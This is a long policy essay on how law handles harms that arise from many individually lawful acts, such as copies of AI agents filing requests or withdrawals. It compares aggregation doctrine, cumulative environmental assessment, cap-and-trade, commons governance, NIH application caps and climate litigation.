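If one restaurant owner sends twelve employees to deposit her money, the bank must report $108,000 once it knows that the deposits are on her behalf. The bank may count as knowing this even if each teller saw only one deposit. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court held that a bank's knowledge is the sum of what its employees know.

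The owner could instead spread the deposits over twelve days. The bank would have no duty to add them, since no day's total exceeds $10,000. She has done nothing wrong if her restaurant simply takes in $9,000 a day, but if she spread the deposits out to avoid a report, she has committed a crime and might face the higher maximum sentence because the total is over $100,000.

Next, suppose the money belongs to twelve strangers who each sold a used car that morning. The bank has nothing to report, and nobody has committed an offence. This is sensible, because the reports are meant to reveal when one person has a large amount of cash, and none of the twelve does.

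Finally, suppose twelve copies of one AI agent each serve one of the strangers, and each copy books a courier to take its user's $9,000 to the bank. The result is the same, because there are still twelve owners with $9,000 each. Even if a court pooled everything the copies knew, as the appeals court did with the bank's employees, it would find no hidden sum of $108,000. But if one courier carried all twelve envelopes, the word "by" in the regulation might require the bank to add them up as deposits by one person, whoever owned the cash. The same argument could apply to the agents if copies of a model counted as one actor, which these rules don't settle.

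The developer could also supply the missing plan. Suppose a company designed its agent to keep clients' deposits below $10,000, and the agent told a client with $18,000 to deposit it in two halves. If the client and the company did this to avoid the report, the client would be structuring, and the company might be guilty of assisting. A law-following agent should refuse to give that advice. Here the aggregation doctrine and law-following AI work well together, because the rule specifies which earlier acts the agent should consider. An agent that keeps no record of the client's last deposit could still miss the pattern.

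Bank withdrawals are a clearer example of what the rules leave out. Suppose 12,000 customers each withdraw $9,000 on the same morning, all advised by separate copies of the same agent. The bank loses $108 million in deposits and may have to close. Each customer withdrew their own money for a sensible reason, in an amount below the reporting threshold, and without any agreement with the others. None of the rules in the table would add any of these withdrawals together.

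### Why courts seldom add up the acts of strangers

Porat and Posner distinguish two kinds of adding. In factual aggregation, a court combines uncertain claims. If two independent claims each have a 40 per cent chance of being valid, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one is valid (1 − 0.6 × 0.6), but courts would usually reject both. In normative aggregation, the facts are clear and a court combines wrongs that are each too slight to count. For example, a seller might make statements that fall just short of fraud and later commit a breach that is not quite serious. Adding up the harm from lawful acts resembles normative aggregation, since nobody doubts what each household or customer did.

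In their view, courts generally refuse to add mainly because dividing the law into separate claims makes it easier for people to know their duties and for judges to decide cases, although it forces courts to ignore morally relevant information. They want courts to add more often where this is easy. *Implementing Aggregation in Law* (2013), a reply, objects that they give no clear account of how courts should do it. Its own proposal covers only factual aggregation in suits for damages, so it would not help when the acts being added are all lawful.

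There may also be no wrong to add. Porat and Posner imagine a driver who hits a pedestrian and then crashes into the pedestrian's house. Each time, taking more care would have cost slightly more than the expected harm, so neither act was negligent. If the care would have cost 10 each time and the expected harm was 9, the total cost of care is 20 and the total expected harm is 18, so the driver is still not negligent. By the same reasoning, a million lawful acts that each do more good than harm might produce a large harm and an even larger benefit.

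This reasoning holds only where the total harm is the sum of the separate harms. Where acts interact or cross a threshold, two acts that would each cause 9 in harm alone might cause 30 together. Spending 20 on care would then be worthwhile, even though neither act looks careless on its own. Bank runs and overloaded offices work this way, so courts can't dismiss the total harm just because each act passes the test.

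They would still have to decide whom to hold responsible. Porat and Posner's private-law examples of adding across people mostly involve many victims of one wrongdoer, such as a factory whose radiation raises the yearly number of cancer cases from 100 to 125. Aggregate harm by AI agents usually has many contributors and often no wrongdoer. Porat and Posner find that adding across people is "largely absent in criminal law", probably because it could violate defendants' constitutional rights. The exceptions they give, such as American racketeering law, depend on membership of a common enterprise.

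Fair warning is a good reason for this caution. The restaurant owner can count her own deposits, but a customer who withdraws $9,000 cannot know that 10,000 others have done the same that morning. If the bank could have survived 10,000 withdrawals, a rule that punished only later customers would punish them for when they arrived.

Legislators and regulators have more freedom than courts to add acts together, because they can estimate the total harm in advance. Porat and Posner give the example of the US Environmental Protection Agency, which can compare lung cancer rates with and without factory pollution and order the factories to emit less, even if it can't identify a single victim. Speed limits also protect people nobody can name in advance. A driver can obey a speed limit without knowing how many other cars are on the road, but the limit doesn't reduce the number of cars.

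## The case for judging each permit by its cumulative impact

Regulators who approve activities in advance can consider their combined effect before it causes harm. On this view, an official should add the likely effect of a proposed activity to the effects of everyone else's, and approve the application only if the total is acceptable.

Economics has a name for the worry behind this idea, the "tyranny of small decisions", from Alfred Kahn's *The tyranny of small decisions* (1966). His example is Ithaca, New York, which lost its passenger trains. Most residents would have preferred to keep them, but trip by trip they chose the car, the bus or the plane, and the service ended. In a passage that Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) reproduces, Kahn points out that if a hundred consumers each choose x, and the market turns their choices into one large decision, they might not have voted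 for it.

The environmental scientist William Odum (1982) applied the phrase to nature in *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions*. Between 1950 and 1970, almost half the marshland on the coasts of Connecticut and Massachusetts disappeared as people converted hundreds of small tracts. Nobody planned to destroy half of it, and Odum thinks the public would probably have voted to preserve it, though he cites no survey. He also attributes the decline of the Florida Everglades to canals, roads, retirement villages and wells added one at a time.

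Odum wanted stronger authorities with a view of the whole system. He was pessimistic about getting them, because politicians find it much easier to decide about a single tract of land than to plan for a region. Cumulative assessment is a compromise in which the official still decides about one tract but has to take the others into account.

### How an assessment works

Suppose a farmer applies to take water from a river. The official first chooses the affected resource, the river's flow in August, when it is lowest. She then sets a baseline, the natural flow of 100 units. Next she lists the past, present and foreseeable uses. Existing farms take 25 units, and a cannery that has a permit but has not opened yet will take eight. The new farm wants ten, which brings the estimated total to 43 and leaves 57 in the river. She compares this with a limit, the 60 units that the fish need to survive.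 She can then refuse the permit, or grant it on condition that the farmer takes no more than seven units in August.

Taking ten units from a river's flow of 100 would look harmless to an official who considered that application alone. The baseline used to measure each reduction matters just as much. Suppose officials approve any permit that reduces the *current* flow by no more than a tenth. Five farms in a row could pass that test and still bring the flow down to 90, 81, 73, 66 and then 59 units, which is below the minimum allowed.

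The procedure puts latecomers at a disadvantage. The new farm is refused a permit even though it does no more harm per litre than the old ones. A cap on the total partly avoids this disadvantage.

### The American rule

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), a 1970 US law, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions, including many permits for private projects. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, issued regulations that defined cumulative impact as the effect of an action added to other past, present and reasonably foreseeable actions, whoever carries them out. Under this definition, such impacts can result from "individually minor but collectively significant" actions. Kolt described AI agents in very similar terms almost half a century later.

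The definition of cumulative impact did not require projects to share an owner, plan or agreement before an agency considered their effects together, unlike the aggregation doctrines for cash deposits and tax plans. Mondaq's *Cumulative Impacts Analysis of Forest Thinning Project Inadequate Under NEPA* describes a 2025 case in which a federal appeals court faulted the Forest Service for assessing a thinning project without considering the foreseeable effects of a related restoration project.

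However, NEPA lets an agency approve a project even after finding that a river will run dry, as long as the agency has studied the matter properly.

Most of the 1978 framework is now gone. The Council on Environmental Quality required agencies to consider cumulative impacts from 1978 to 2020 and again from 2022 through 2024 (Kranz and Perls, *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*, 2025). In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 1977 order that had told the Council to write regulations. The Council withdrew all of its regulations the next month, reasoning that without the order it might have no power to bind other agencies. Its *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) made the withdrawal final. Each agency now follows its own procedures, and the Council's guidance is that agencies should avoid the concept of cumulative impacts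 when they revise them.

The Supreme Court then read the statute itself more narrowly in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (May 2025). A railway company and seven Utah counties wanted to build an 88-mile line to carry waxy crude oil out of the Uinta Basin. The Surface Transportation Board, which licenses railways, approved the line after studying its effects. An appeals court overturned the approval, partly because the Board had not analysed the extra drilling in the basin or the refining of the oil.

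All eight justices who took part sided with the Board. Justice Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that an agency need not analyse projects that are separate in time or place, or outside its authority. He also wrote that judges should defer to agencies on how far their analysis should extend. Three justices would have decided the case on the narrower ground that the Board had no power to reject the railway because of the oil it would carry.

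Strictly speaking, the dispute was about harm that the railway would encourage elsewhere, rather than the sum of many projects' effects on one resource. WilmerHale's *One Year After Seven County* (2026) notes that the Court did not specifically address cumulative effects, and Duquesne University School of Law's *NEPA, Reconsidered* concludes that the ruling narrows them without eliminating them. Paterson (2026), in *After Cumulative Effects*, is more pessimistic, arguing that the Court stopped asking whether an effect was foreseeable and now asks whether the agency has jurisdiction over it. The Court left an exception for interrelated projects so close in time and place that they form a single project. Legal Planet's *A Critical Analysis of the Seven Counties Opinion* (2025) calls this exception potentially significant.

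The Court assumed that other agencies would review the separate projects. Kranz and Perls object that the Court offered no evidence for this, and that more projects may soon be exempt from review. Even if the reviews are done well, one agency can study only the railway and another only the wells, with no one comparing the total impact with a limit.

### Splitting projects in Europe

A developer can defeat an assessment by splitting one large project into pieces that each look minor. American lawyers call this segmentation. Kranz and Perls think *Seven County* may blur the line between a segment and a "separate project".

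EU law requires an environmental assessment for projects likely to have significant effects, and lets member states set size thresholds for many types of project. Ireland required one for peat extraction only on sites of 50 hectares or more. In *Commission v Ireland* (1999), the EU's Court of Justice noted that no peat project had ever undergone an assessment, although machines had greatly intensified small-scale extraction and valuable bogs were disappearing. It ruled that a state may not set thresholds that let developers avoid assessment by splitting projects, or that ignore the projects' combined effect. The parallel with AI agents is close because machinery had increased total extraction while each site stayed below the threshold.

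The Court applied the same principle to Madrid's series of schemes to rebuild its ring road in *Ecologistas en Acción* (2008). It went further in *Marktgemeinde Straßwalchen* (2015), a case about exploratory gas drilling in Austria, holding that authorities have to consider the drilling together with other projects, including those of a different kind. The European rule therefore also covers the combined effects of projects by unrelated parties.

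These cases are about whether authorities must assess a project's impact, not whether they must refuse a permit. The EU's Habitats Directive is stricter for protected nature sites. Authorities must assess a project "in combination with other plans or projects", and can normally approve it only if they are certain it will not damage the site.

### Yahey v. British Columbia

In *Yahey v. British Columbia* (2021), the Supreme Court of British Columbia, Canada, held that the combined effect of authorised projects was unlawful. The case concerns the Blueberry River First Nations, whose ancestors joined Treaty 8 in 1900. The treaty protects their right to hunt, trap and fish, except on land that the government has "taken up" for purposes such as settlement, mining and lumbering. Over several decades the Province authorised gas wells, pipelines, roads, logging, farm clearing and hydroelectric works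 across their territory.

Earlier claims of this kind had challenged a single authorisation or a particular provision. Blueberry argued that the projects together had infringed its rights, even though no single project had. The Province replied that the treaty allowed it to take up land, and that the question was whether it had taken so much that no meaningful rights remained.

Much of the trial was about measuring industrial disturbance. Justice Burke found that by September 2018, 85 per cent of the claim area was within 250 metres of an industrial disturbance, and 91 per cent was within 500 metres. The federal guideline for caribou allows disturbance of at most 35 per cent of a herd's range, a level that gives the herd only a 60 per cent chance of sustaining itself. In one heavily logged district, forest older than 140 years covered 9 per cent of the land, compared with 17 to 33 per cent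 under natural conditions.

The Province maintained that loggers had harvested only 11 per cent of the core of the territory in 40 years, or about 200,000 of 1.8 million hectares. But the 1.8 million hectares included lakes, rivers and mountain tops. Blueberry's lawyers compared the roughly 110,000 hectares logged in the district with its 280,000 hectares of harvestable forest, which gives 39 per cent before counting oil and gas development. The judge called the Province's figure "a gross under-estimation" and estimated that, with roads and oil and gas included, the affected share was probably between 50 and 75 per cent.

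The evidence also showed that compliance did little to limit the total. The core held 56 per cent of the harvestable land but had supplied 87 per cent of the timber. Ministry staff asked the logging companies to move more of their work to the outlying forest. The companies did not, and said they were already meeting the legal requirements.

Justice Burke held that the Province had breached the treaty by allowing development on this scale without assessing its cumulative impact. She declared that the Province could not keep authorising activities that infringed the treaty, but suspended the declaration for six months and told both sides to negotiate enforceable ways to manage the cumulative impact. Hamilton and Ettinger (2021) write in *Yahey v British Columbia and the Clarification of the Standard* that no court had previously based a treaty infringement on the cumulative effects of multiple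 projects. The Province did not appeal, and in 2023 it signed an agreement with Blueberry that included limits on new disturbance by oil and gas companies.

*Yahey* is the best evidence so far that a court can find the combined effect of many projects unlawful without finding any one of them unlawful. This was possible because one government had authorised all the projects, so the judge could hold it responsible without deciding which company had gone too far. That government had also made a constitutionally protected promise to a particular people, which gave her a limit against which to measure the projects' combined effect. The households at the hypothetical public office have no such promise, and no authority approves their requests. The remedy was also slow, since the Province had known of Blueberry's concerns for at least ten years.

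### Platforms and AI models

The nearest digital equivalents in EU law apply to companies rather than permits. Article 34 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess, at least once a year, the systemic risks from the design or use of their services. These include risks to elections, fundamental rights and public health. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable measures against those risks.

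A platform therefore has to add up effects across its own users. If a change in ranking alters each person's news feed only slightly, the platform should still consider how the change affects an election. It does not have to include the effects of rival platforms. Article 35 lists cooperation with other providers as one possible measure, and a board of national regulators publishes a yearly report on the most prominent and recurrent risks, but nobody has to compare the platforms' combined effect with a limit.

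The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk similarly covers foreseeable harm to "society as a whole" that can spread at scale. Uuk and colleagues adopt this definition for their review. Unlike California's definition of catastrophic risk, it doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident. An accompanying recital mentions chain reactions that could affect an entire city. Under Article 55, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce the systemic risks their models pose.

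The definition also requires that the risk be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of those models. This may exclude much aggregate harm, because a model without those capabilities can fill in a benefit form. The Commission's 2025 code of practice, which providers can follow to show that they comply, singles out four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Providers who sign it must look for other systemic risks too, but they would have to identify risks such as an overloaded tax office themselves.

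Suppose five AI providers each cause 60 extra requests a day at the public office, which can handle 1,000 and already receives 800. Each provider looks only at its own agents, predicts 860 requests and reports no problem, but the office receives 1,100. Under the 1978 American definition, each provider would have had to count the other four providers' requests as well. Competitors are unlikely to share the usage figures needed for this, so a regulator would probably have to collect them.

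### Delay, baselines and missing permits

Delay is the most common complaint. Orrick's *The Supreme Court Issues a Major Course Correction* (2025) recounts that the justices in *Seven County* described NEPA as a "legislative acorn" that had grown into a "judicial oak" and hindered construction. Bloomberg Law's *Kavanaugh Urges NEPA Course Correction* cites an Alaskan gold mine that started production 17 years late because of reviews and lawsuits. Lawyers who have represented mining interests wrote the article and chose an extreme case, but delay is a real problem, and it would be prohibitive for AI agents. Even the US Interior Department's emergency procedure, which cuts a full environmental statement from two years to 28 days, is far too slow for an agent that files a request in seconds. Assessing agents' acts is only practical if one study covers a very large number of them.

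Critics can also call the baseline arbitrary. In *Yahey*, the same logging came to 11 per cent or 39 per cent, depending on the baseline. The judge had a good reason to prefer the higher measure, because it left out areas that can't be logged, such as lakes. The choice is harder at the public office. If the baseline is the old rate of two requests per household, the three extra requests count as damage, although all five are justified. An official who treated the old rate as natural would be protecting the office from people exercising their rights.

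The third difficulty is that most AI actions need nobody's permission. An agent can file an appeal or move a customer's savings without first going through an official who could add up the total effect. Lawmakers could require a permit earlier, when a model is released, but the regulator would then have to forecast what millions of users will ask the model to do. The office could also create its own permit stage by accepting automated requests only through registered accounts and approving no new accounts once the queue reaches a limit. But a household denied an account could still have an AI assistant write the request, then print and mail it.

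## The case for capping the total

Supporters of caps want legislators to decide how much of an activity society can bear, divide that total into shares, and leave people and firms free to act within their shares. Officials then don't have to judge whether each new farm, boat or benefit claim would push the total too high.

An AI agent can obey a cap by checking that its user holds an allowance, without knowing what other agents are doing. If every agent obeys, the total is limited, provided the cap covers the right activity and is set at the right level.

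### How cap and trade works

Under cap and trade, a government issues a fixed number of allowances and lets their holders sell them. Suppose two power plants each emit 100 tonnes of a pollutant a year, and legislators set a combined limit of 120 tonnes. The regulator gives each plant 60 allowances. At the end of the year, each plant must hand over one allowance for every tonne it has emitted or pay a large fine.

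Plant A can cut its emissions for €10 a tonne, while Plant B, which is older, would have to spend €50. Without trading, each plant cuts 40 tonnes, which costs A €400 and B €2,000. With trading, B will pay up to €50 for an allowance and A will accept anything above €10. If they agree on €30, B buys 40 allowances for €1,200 and keeps emitting 100 tonnes. A spends €800 to cut 80 tonnes and emits 20. The total is still 120 tonnes, but the cuts cost €800 instead of €2,400, and each plant is €800 better off than without trading.

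As Hsu points out in *Prices versus quantities*, a charge on each tonne would also leave the cuts to the plant that can make them cheaply. But a government that sets a charge has to wait to find out the total. At €30 a tonne, A cuts all its emissions and B cuts none, so the total is 100 tonnes. If higher fuel prices then raise A's cost of cutting to €40, A pays the charge instead and the total rises to 200. Under the cap, the total would stay at 120 and the allowance price would rise to between €40 and €50. At real plants, each further cut costs more than the last, so the total would rise by less under a charge, but it would still rise, while the cap would hold it fixed.

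### When a cap beats a charge

A regulator who knew every firm's costs could reach the same result with a cap or a charge. In "Prices vs. Quantities" (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman worked out which is better when she has to guess those costs. If reducing harm costs more than she expected, firms under a cap must still make the full reduction, which may be enormously expensive. Under a charge they reduce it less, and the public suffers more harm.

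The better choice depends on two slopes. Let b be the rate at which the harm from one more tonne rises as the total grows, and c the rate at which the cost of cutting one more tonne rises as firms cut more. If σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about costs, the expected advantage of a charge over a cap is

σ²(c − b) / 2c²

The charge is better if the result is positive, and the cap is better if it is negative. For example, if σ² is 16, c is 1 and b is 3, the result is −16, so the cap is better. If b is 0.5 instead, the result is +4 and the charge is better. Greater uncertainty widens the gap between the two methods but doesn't change which is better.

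Jensen and Vestergaard (2003) discuss Weitzman's rule in the context of fisheries. Economists who have applied it to greenhouse gases have often favoured a charge, because warming depends on the gases that have built up over decades, so the harm from an extra tonne hardly changes with one year's total. At the hypothetical public office described earlier, by contrast, going from 200,000 to 210,000 requests a year does almost no harm, but each request above 250,000 lengthens the queue. The rule therefore tends to favour a cap where harm has a threshold, as it does in many of the worst cases of aggregate harm.

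His comparison assumes a single fixed fee. A fee that rose with the length of the queue would limit the total more reliably, but it would also deter the households least able to pay.

### Sulphur dioxide in the United States

Coal-fired power stations emit sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain. In 1990 Congress created a trading programme to cut these emissions. *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012) reviews how it performed. The programme covered the 263 most polluting generating units from 1995 and about 3,200 units from 2000, when a national cap of 8.95 million tons a year, half the 1980 level, took effect. The government gave the allowances away and fined owners $2,000 for each ton they emitted without one. Monitors measured emissions continuously, and nearly every plant complied.

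Emissions from power plants fell from 15.9 million tons in 1990 to 10.2 million in 2004, even though plants generated 25 per cent more electricity from coal. The 2004 figure was still above the cap because owners could bank unused allowances for later years. The programme therefore limited the sum over many years rather than the total in each year. Emissions reached the target of 8.95 million tons in 2007 and fell to 5.1 million by 2010. Studies estimate that the programme cost between 15 and 90 per cent less than various rules prescribing how plants should cut emissions would have.

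Part of the success came from railway deregulation, which had made it much cheaper to ship low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana. Emissions from the plants concerned were already falling between 1985 and 1993. Schmalensee and Stavins attribute about a third of the early reductions to this change and two thirds to the trading programme.

The programme's benefits were between $59 billion and $116 billion a year, against costs of $0.5 billion to $2 billion. More than 95 per cent of the benefits were to human health, because people breathed in fewer fine particles. Congress had been trying to protect forests and lakes, where the gains were small. It had no credible estimate of the benefits of different caps, and chose a cap that seemed affordable and politically impressive. A cap makes the total predictable, but legislators can still set it at the wrong level.

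The cap was difficult to correct because the 1990 law didn't let the Environmental Protection Agency tighten it when evidence of the health damage emerged. The agency tried to do so through a separate rule in 2005, and the allowance price went above $1,200 after a decade of stability. In July 2008 a court struck the rule down, and the price fell from $315 to $115 in a day. The replacement rule relied on limits for each state and left little reason to trade across the country, and by the 2012 auction an allowance cost 56 cents.

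### Carbon dioxide in Europe

The EU Emissions Trading System has run since 2005 and covers about 45 per cent of the EU's greenhouse gas emissions, according to OGN's *European carbon emissions fall 1.3pc in 2025*. Emissions in the sectors it covers are now about half their 2005 level, and the target is a 62 per cent cut by 2030. They fell only 1.3 per cent in 2025. The Brussels Times' *EU power, industry emissions fall as carbon trading system expands* reports that emissions from power generation fell by nearly 11 per cent in 2024.

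Marine Link's *EU Emissions Trading System Sustains Downward Trend in Emissions* (2026) overstates the system's effect by crediting it with halving emissions. Governments also subsidised wind and solar power, and Semenova's *Greenhouse gas emissions continue to fall in the EU* cites the economic downturn as another cause. To isolate the system's effect, Bayer and Aklin (2020) estimated what emissions would have been without it. They found a much smaller effect. The system cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 1.2 billion tonnes between 2008 and 2016, when allowances were cheap, or 3.8 per cent of total emissions.

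The price of allowances remains hard to predict. In spring 2026, analysts at S&P Global expected it to average €68 in the second quarter and €72 in the third, and listed political intervention among the risks.

### Shares of the catch

If a regulator caps a fishery's total catch without dividing it, every crew has a reason to race to catch fish before the others do. Catch shares remove that reason by guaranteeing each boat, firm or community a fraction of the total. Holders can often sell their shares.

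In "Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?", Costello, Gaines and Lynham (2008) compared 11,135 fisheries from 1950 to 2003. They counted a fishery as collapsed if its catch fell below a tenth of its highest recorded level. By 2003, collapse was about half as common among the 121 fisheries with tradable catch shares as among the rest.

Critics object that a small catch doesn't always mean few fish, because a regulator may have lowered the limit to let a stock recover. Countries that adopt catch shares also tend to manage fisheries well in other ways. Costello and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing similar fisheries, but such comparisons can't account for every difference.

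The benefit of catch shares seems to come more from capping the catch than from dividing it, though how much comes from each is unclear. In "Can catch share fisheries better track management targets?", Melnychuk and colleagues (2012) examined 345 fish stocks. Fishers over-exploited 9 per cent of the stocks under catch shares, 13 per cent of those under an undivided cap, and 41 per cent of those where regulators limited only fishing effort, such as the number of days at sea. Neither the cap nor the division into shares had a detectable effect on the quantity of fish in the sea.

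### Limits that users set themselves

The users of a resource sometimes cap its use without waiting for legislators. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how communities manage a commons, a shared resource that is hard to fence off and that each use diminishes. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she identified eight principles that long-lasting arrangements tended to share.

One of her successful cases is Törbel, a Swiss village whose residents have shared high summer pastures for centuries. A rule recorded in 1517 forbids anyone to send more cows up the mountain than they can feed through the winter. Winter hay depends on a household's own land, so the rule both limits the total herd and divides it among households. Neighbours can easily count cows, and the official who fined offenders kept half the money. Someone who bought land in the village didn't automatically gain a right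 to the pasture.

The fishery off Bodrum in Turkey was one of the failures Elinor Ostrom studied. Small local boats fished there profitably until trawlers, spearfishers, part-time fishers and tourist charter boats joined them. These groups used different equipment, had different interests and never agreed on a common limit. As more boats competed for the same fish, incomes fell.

Several of Ostrom's principles are hard to apply to a large and changing population of AI agents:

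| Principle | Does it presuppose a small, stable and identifiable group? |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | Users must be identifiable |
| Rules that fit local conditions | No |
| Users can help change the rules | Much easier if the group is small and stable |
| Monitors who are users or answer to them | Users must be identifiable; a small group makes this cheap |
| Penalties that start low and rise with repeated offences | Offenders must be identifiable and likely to return |
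| Cheap, local ways to settle disputes | Much easier if the group is small |
| Governments respect the users' right to organise | No, but there must be a group able to organise |
| Larger systems built up from smaller groups | No, although each smaller group needs the conditions above |

An AI agent that exists for ten minutes has no reputation to protect, and a rising scale of penalties would have little effect on it. Reputation and penalties can have more effect on its developer and user, who last longer. A few dozen AI companies could in principle form a group of the kind Ostrom described and limit what their agents do to a shared resource, but millions of users could do this only if organisations represented them. Software may also make monitoring easier than it was in Törbel, at least where agents have to identify themselves.

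### Six grant applications a year

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, already caps grant applications, partly because of AI. From the deadline of 25 September 2025, it accepts at most six applications a year from any principal investigator, the scientist who leads a project. NIH (2025) reports evidence that AI tools had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 applications in a single round. It also bars applications that AI has substantially written, but the cap applies whether or not an investigator uses AI. Resubmissions count towards the cap, while most training grants and applications for conference funding don't.

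The limit affects few people. According to NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025), only 1.3 per cent of applicants submitted more than six applications in 2024. Enforcement is fairly easy because investigators apply through registered accounts. They must also track how many applications they submit, according to UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*. The timing is less simple, because applications for deadlines between late September and December 2025 count towards the 2026 limit (Indiana University, 2025).

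This rule caps each person's applications rather than the total. Suppose 50,000 investigators send 75,000 applications a year. If AI made writing so easy that all of them used their full allowance, reviewers would receive 300,000 applications, and nobody would have broken the rule. The limit stops a few people from flooding the system but doesn't stop everyone from applying a little more often, which is how the hypothetical public office became overloaded.

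Some scientists who had good reason to apply often have complained about NIH's limit of six applications. An investigator writing in UW School of Nursing's *What the New NIH Grant Submission Cap Means for Investigators* describes a common strategy of "taking as many shots as we can" to improve the odds of funding, which the limit now rules out. A joint application with two principal investigators also counts toward the limit for both of them. But University of Maryland, Baltimore's *NOT-OD-25-132* (2025) explains that the limit doesn't cover co-investigators, who have a less senior formal role. A scientist who has used all six applications could therefore join a project as a co-investigator and have a colleague lead it.

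Scientists raised that possibility when the agency proposed a different cap in 2026, which would limit how many grants an investigator may hold at once. R&D World's *NIH proposes grant cap that could help some labs and strain others* reports that a maximum of four could free up to $3.5 billion for other researchers. Donna Ginther, whose research the agency cited, worried that a leading Alzheimer's scientist with an excellent idea might already be at the limit. In NIH's *What We Heard From You Regarding the Proposed Cap* (2026), 40 per cent of respondents opposed the plan. Respondents were also concerned that teams would reassign formal leadership roles, and that applicants would submit fewer but larger proposals, which a limit on the number of grants gives them good reason to do.

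### What to count

If the law capped AI activity, agents and their users would adapt to whatever it counted. If a public office limited the number of requests, an AI assistant could put three complaints into one long letter. The office could instead count the staff time each request needs, as British authorities do for freedom-of-information requests, but someone has to read a request before estimating that time. A limit on orders is simpler on a stock exchange because the exchange's computers already record each order.

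Limiting the number of agents would be a poor substitute for capping the total. One agent can file a single claim or 10,000, and a user could replace ten agents with one that works ten times as fast. Compute, the processing power that AI systems use, is easier to meter because much of it sits in large data centres. But drafting a tax appeal takes very little compute, while a harmless scientific simulation can take a great deal. A compute cap would also loosen each time developers made their models more efficient. It resembles the limits on fishing boats' days at sea, which did much worse than limits on the catch.

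Some aggregate harms, such as a slow loss of expertise in universities or courts, have no sensible unit to cap. A regulator can count benefit claims, but not the times when a student would have learned more from a teacher than from a chatbot.

### Who sets the total and who gets a share

The body that runs a scarce service usually knows its capacity and could set the total. The hypothetical public office, which can handle 2.5 requests per household, might allow each household two and keep the remaining 50,000 requests for urgent cases. If all households have five justified requests a year, the cap removes the queue but leaves 250,000 of those requests unanswered.

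A serious objection to capping legal claims is that a family that can't appeal against a wrong tax bill loses a right, not just money as a power plant does when it runs out of allowances. Trading would make matters worse, because a poor household might sell its two appeals to a landlord. The office could forbid sales, but would then lose the flexibility that makes cap and trade cheap. According to *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities*, fixed quotas can be more efficient than tradable ones when the regulated goods are not perfect substitutes. An appeal over housing is no substitute for one over tax, so if people could swap allowances between offices, the overload might move to the weakest office.

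Caps are easier to defend when nobody has a strong claim to more than the cap allows. For example, a town's restaurants could agree to accept only one reservation per diner per evening, and this wouldn't deprive anyone of a meal they were entitled to.

How to divide the allowances is a separate choice. Equal shares seem fair but require proof that each account belongs to a different person. Shares based on past use won political support for the sulphur programme, but they reward whoever automated first. Past use is also a bad guide to an activity that doubles every few months. An auction raises money but favours the rich.

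A cap could also come too late. Ten years passed between the sulphur law and the full national cap. An activity that doubled every six months would grow about a millionfold in that time. A cap on AI activity would have to be in place before the harm was obvious, or start as an emergency measure that a regulator could later adjust.

### New accounts and other countries

A per-person limit gives people a reason to invent false identities. The grant limit largely avoids this because universities employ most applicants and know who they are. An office that accepts requests from any e-mail address lacks that protection and would need a reliable way to tell whom each agent acts for.

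Agents can also run in another country, so a cap on domestic compute would encourage users to rent machines abroad, just as a cap on one country's factories can move production elsewhere. The office can avoid this by counting requests where they arrive, since a claim for a local benefit has to reach the local office wherever the agent runs. This doesn't work for a resource that several countries share. *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman, 2019) finds that each government's best choice between a charge and a cap depends on its own costs and benefits. A country that suffers little of the harm may therefore prefer a charge even where the group would do better with a cap.

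### Budgets and currencies for agents

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto propose building limits into the markets where agents trade. They expect agents to trade with each other faster than people can supervise. They call these markets a "sandbox economy" and think that, without intervention, it will be highly permeable, meaning that a crash among agents could easily spread to the human economy.

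One of their ideas is to give agents a separate currency. For example, if two assistants want the same holiday flat for their users, one could let the other have it in return for a payment, then spend that payment later on something its user values more. People might also buy agent currency with ordinary money to get a budget of compute or "real-world action". Regulators would supervise the exchange between currencies so that trouble in the agents' market would have less effect outside it.

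Tomašev and colleagues present the currency as a way to insulate markets and coordinate agents, not as a legal cap. It could become one if agents had to spend it on each act outside the sandbox and an authority fixed the supply. Every filing or booking would then use up part of a known total. But a single currency would limit only the total across all acts, so agents could still spend the entire supply on filings in the same court in the same week. To protect the court, the authority would need a separate budget for court filings, and it would again have to decide how many filings the court can handle.

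The allocation could also be unfair. Tomašev and colleagues cite early evidence that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users, so people with the best agents might collect most of the currency even if everyone started with the same amount. One company also could not create such a system alone. The effect of agents' dealings on the wider economy depends on everyone who deploys them, and a developer that restricted its own agents would lose customers to competitors that did not.

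## The case for making lawful contributors answer in court

A cap prevents harm only if legislators set it in time. If they don't, the people harmed may go to court. Supporters of this route think judges should be able to hold one contributor responsible for its share of a large harm, even if everything it did was lawful. Climate litigation is the fullest test of the idea, because governments licensed most of the power stations, refineries and oil wells behind global warming, and hardly any of these facilities made a measurable difference alone.

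Some claimants want a court to order a government or company to emit less. Others want money for damage or for protection against it. Both must show that they are entitled to sue and that the defendant owed them a duty that a permit did not remove. They must also link the defendant's emissions to the harm and ask for something a court can usefully order. Even then, the judges may decide that legislators should settle the matter.

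### Who may sue

Courts usually want a claimant who is harmed more than other people, but climate change affects everyone. In its climate case against the Netherlands, the Dutch foundation Urgenda had the advantage of a Dutch law that lets organisations sue on behalf of a general interest. Smuha thought the case would be hard to repeat.

The European Court of Human Rights gave organisations a similar role in *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* (2024). Four elderly women and an association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women complained that weak climate policy exposed them to dangerous heat. The judges rejected the four women's complaints because none had shown an especially severe risk to herself. They accepted the association's complaint because an association could represent many people in one case, while admitting every affected individual would have let almost anyone sue.

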